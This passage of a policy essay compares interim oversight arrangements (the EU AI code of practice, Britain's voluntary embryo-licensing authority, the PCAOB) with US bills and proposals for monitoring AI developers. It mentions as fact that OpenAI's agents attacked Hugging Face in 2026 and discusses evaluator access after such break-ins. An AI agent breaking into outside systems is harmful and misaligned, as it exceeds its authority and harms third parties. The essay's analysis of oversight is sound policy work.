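| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the Act for the code |
| 10 July 2025 | Experts' final version appears |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties begin |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains its enforcement powers |

A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties applied to all five companies whether or not they signed.

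The division of control rights is unusually clear. Officials called the meetings and made the final decision on whether the code was adequate, while experts wrote the drafts and weighed the comments. Companies took part without a veto, although they could threaten not to sign. Some critics thought the companies had weakened the code, while others thought it was too burdensome for them.

The year between the duties taking effect and enforcement starting gave developers time to adapt and the AI Office time to hire. But the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models during that year, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, less than three weeks before it ended.

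The EU case is a poor guide to getting a law passed, because legislators had agreed on the Act before most of the experts began work. Developers that signed the code also knew when the penalties would start, unlike American companies considering a voluntary promise.

### Tools for a handover

British ministers never set an end date for the Voluntary Licensing Authority, and it lasted six years. European legislators set one for their interim arrangement, and the Commission received its powers on the promised day. An end date can cause harm if no successor is ready, as happened when the Public Oversight Board closed. Officials can extend the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day limit, so it does not force a handover.

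A private evaluator can put time limits on its own agreements with AI companies, even though it cannot set a deadline for Congress. METR, for instance, could sign an 18-month agreement and publish an assessment before renewing it. The company would then have to explain publicly why the old terms were still good enough.

A trigger makes a voluntary duty binding when a stated event occurs. Under the AI Act, the Commission could impose common rules if the code of practice was unfinished by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office judged it inadequate. Companies considering blocking the code knew that officials might write the rules instead. This trigger had a deadline, a standard and a body to judge whether the standard was met. Demis Hassabis's plan to make testing compulsory once the tests are "effective and robust" has a standard, but no deadline and no one assigned to judge whether it has been met.

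A contract can also set a trigger. A developer could agree that any break-in by its agents automatically gives an evaluator access to the logs for a month. Under such a contract, OpenAI would not have had to decide whether to invite METR after the Hugging Face attack, but a court might take longer than a month to enforce the agreement.

An interim body's records are easy to neglect. The surviving papers of the Voluntary Licensing Authority at the Royal College cover only 1985 and 1986, and a 1999 agreement provided for the destruction of unsuccessful applications, according to AIM25. Historians have lost some of the best evidence of what the authority refused to allow. The statutory authority's register covers fertility treatments only from 1 August 1991, as *Why uterine transplantation requires us to rethink the role of the pre-conception* notes, so it has no comparable data on the interim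 years.

The same could happen with AI. METR's fuller reports on OpenAI contain material that it may not publish, and a new federal agency would have no automatic right to them. Evaluators could ask now for a clause that lets them give their complete records to any regulator Congress later creates. The records should include tests the company refused to allow and findings it disputed. Developers would probably insist, reasonably, that the agency protect their trade secrets.

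People who move from an interim body to its statutory successor bring knowledge that was never written down. Anne McLaren served on the Warnock committee, the voluntary authority and then the statutory one, so she could explain to new colleagues why earlier ones had made a choice. An AI agency could likewise recruit evaluators from the interim body, but it would need to keep them off work involving companies whose models they had previously approved. A new agency can also adopt existing rules while it writes better ones, as the PCAOB did in 2003 with the accounting profession's auditing standards.

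In the British handover, the statutory authority started work in November 1990 and spent nine months planning before it took over licensing. The interim body carried on during those months, so clinics always had someone to apply to. Hansard's *Embryology Authority* records that the health minister, Virginia Bottomley, used the interim body's annual meeting to announce when the authority would gain its full powers.

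A handover is easier for a government unit than for a charity. If Congress gave CAISI a statute, it could keep its staff and files, although turnover among its directors has already reduced that advantage.

### Does a working interim body delay the law?

Some people argue that an interim body will delay legislation, because legislators have many urgent problems and will put off one that seems to be under control. The companies can also point to the interim body as proof that a law is unnecessary. Defenders of interim bodies reply that legislators write better laws when they can see which voluntary measures worked.

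| Case | Interim work begins | Statutory powers take effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | March 1985 | August 1991 | 6 years 5 months |
| Recombinant DNA | October 1974 | No general statute | None yet |
| Accounting | 1977 | April 2003 | About 26 years |
| EU general-purpose AI | July 2025, when the code appears | August 2026 | About 13 months |

The gaps may partly exist because people tend to create interim bodies where a law is already hard to pass, so the gaps are weaker evidence than they seem that such bodies delay legislation. Embryo research divided both main British parties, and the government might have avoided legislating on it for years even if scientists had done nothing.

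Accounting offers the strongest evidence for the fear that an interim body will delay legislation. The profession created the board while Congress was threatening to legislate. The threat then faded, and Congress did not have enough votes to revive the idea until investors had lost billions. The firms preferred the board to a statute and had no reason to speed up legislation.

The embryo scientists had the opposite interest. They wanted a statute that would make their work legal, because without one another MP could introduce a bill like Powell's. But a law passed in early 1985 would probably have banned the research, whereas five years later MPs allowed it by a large majority. Opponents of embryo research can fairly say that the voluntary authority helped make it respectable before Parliament decided. *The embryo as moral work object* argues that creating a statutory authority was crucial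 to passing the Act, because it represented public accountability, which the voluntary body could not offer.

An interim body is therefore more likely to delay a law when the companies prefer the interim arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for federal legislation, while other AI developers have lobbied against a regulator. But all six signatories can accept the Accord indefinitely, since it has no penalties.

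The evidence that interim bodies teach legislators is mixed too. Warnock's committee had recommended licensing treatment and research before the voluntary authority existed, so Parliament did not learn the basic design from the authority, though it could learn that clinics would accept inspections. Congress learned more from the accountants' failure, since it gave the PCAOB the compulsory fees, access to records and power to punish that the old board had lacked.

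An interim monitor can reduce total harm even if it delays legislation, as long as the delay is short enough. Suppose Congress would pass a good law in two years without an interim monitor, and the monitor would prevent a quarter of the harm that the law would prevent each year. The monitor then reduces total harm if it delays the law by less than eight months. The limit is two years if the monitor prevents half of that harm, and less than three months if it prevents a tenth. In general, if the monitor prevents a share *e* of that harm and the law would otherwise take *T* years, the delay must be shorter than *Te*/(1 − *e*) years.

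These limits assume that the danger stays the same each year. If models become more dangerous, the added months of delay come when a law would be most useful, so the acceptable delay is shorter. An interim monitor with little access and no power to act could easily do more harm by delaying a law than it prevents, while one that finds serious faults and gets them fixed can justify a long wait. In either case, it would help for the monitor to publish its own failures, because a list of every test that a developer refused to allow would make it harder for legislators to assume that the problem was under control.

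### Bills before Congress

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Any that Congress has not passed when the new one begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The main proposals differ in how much they would change the interim arrangements:

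| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on interim monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI | Establish the centre in law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 | Gives an existing tester a firmer basis |
| FRONTIER Act | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments | Replaces several voluntary promises with duties |
| Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act | Have NIST lead a process to test and verify models | Builds on the agency that houses CAISI |
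| Maria Cantwell's framework | Enforceable NIST standards, independent audits before release and prompt incident reports | Makes outside checks a condition of release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists | Stops the work while Congress builds the monitor |

Republicans hope to pass Obernolte's bill before they lose the House, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The bill would authorize about ten times CAISI's current funding, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The newspaper presents the plan as an attempt to entrench weak regulation. If that is right, a weak statute could cause the same delay as a weak voluntary body, since its supporters could say that Congress had already dealt with AI. Better-funded testers would still help whoever writes the next law.

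The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. No American official has that power today. The order could cover a dangerous training run, but it would be hard to show that a risk is "imminent" when outsiders cannot see inside the company. Lori Trahan's revised version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that she may advance it without Obernolte.

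The superintelligence bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop companies from developing models until Congress creates an agency, whereas the Accord lets them continue in the meantime. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby Congress to create an agency quickly, but also to make it very weak. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking any agency.

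Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats, and Trump could still veto the bill. A sponsor's best chance may be to attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* also notes that some Democrats want NIST to write standards, while others prefer to license AI companies like banks. It warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

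Members of Congress can do some monitoring in the meantime. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Their subpoena power from January gives the request more force. A new cross-party AI caucus in the House plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to help investigate the causes of incidents. Neither effort has an end date or a technical staff comparable to METR's. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), also expects lawmakers to ask how leadership and staffing changes have affected CAISI's capacity and independence.

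### Zoë Baird's commission

Baird wants Congress to create a commission on AI that would deliver a first report within six months. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, representatives of the public and the private sector, including AI developers, and independent experts. She would have it answer four questions:

- What should the federal government do, which abilities does it need to build, and what emergency action can it take meanwhile?
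- What are the responsibilities of developers and of those who use their systems, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

The commission would advise Congress on a law but would not test models itself. Baird also wants embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews right away, so under her proposal monitoring could start before the commission issues its report.

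Her main precedent comes from the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, a charity she then led, convened a task force, which within six months described how intelligence agencies could share information better. Agencies began to adopt its ideas before the official 9/11 Commission had finished its work. The commission's report in July 2004 gave those ideas political weight, and Congress passed a major intelligence reform that December.

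Baird is obviously attached to the example, and the circumstances were unusual, since nearly 3,000 people had died and victims' families pressed Congress to act. Her other precedent, a 1996 commission on the intelligence agencies, is less encouraging. It proposed that the agencies pay more attention to new threats such as terrorism. The advice was good, but it did not bring enough change before the attacks five years later.

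The proposed schedule has also slipped. Baird, writing on 23 October, wanted Congress to be ready to legislate by spring. If the new Congress creates the commission in January, its first report would arrive in July 2027 at the earliest, and a dispute over whom to appoint could easily add months.

A commission could become another reason to postpone legislation, especially for members who have not decided what they want. Congress could reduce that risk by asking for draft legal text as well as a report, and by continuing to work on less disputed measures such as incident reporting. It could also borrow the European trigger, so that the incident reports and outside audits companies now provide voluntarily would become compulsory if Congress had not replaced them by a stated date. Congress would have to pass that trigger as a law, either with the president's signature or over his veto. But the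 bill would be much shorter than one creating an agency, and the six companies have agreed in the Accord that codifying its steps "may make sense".
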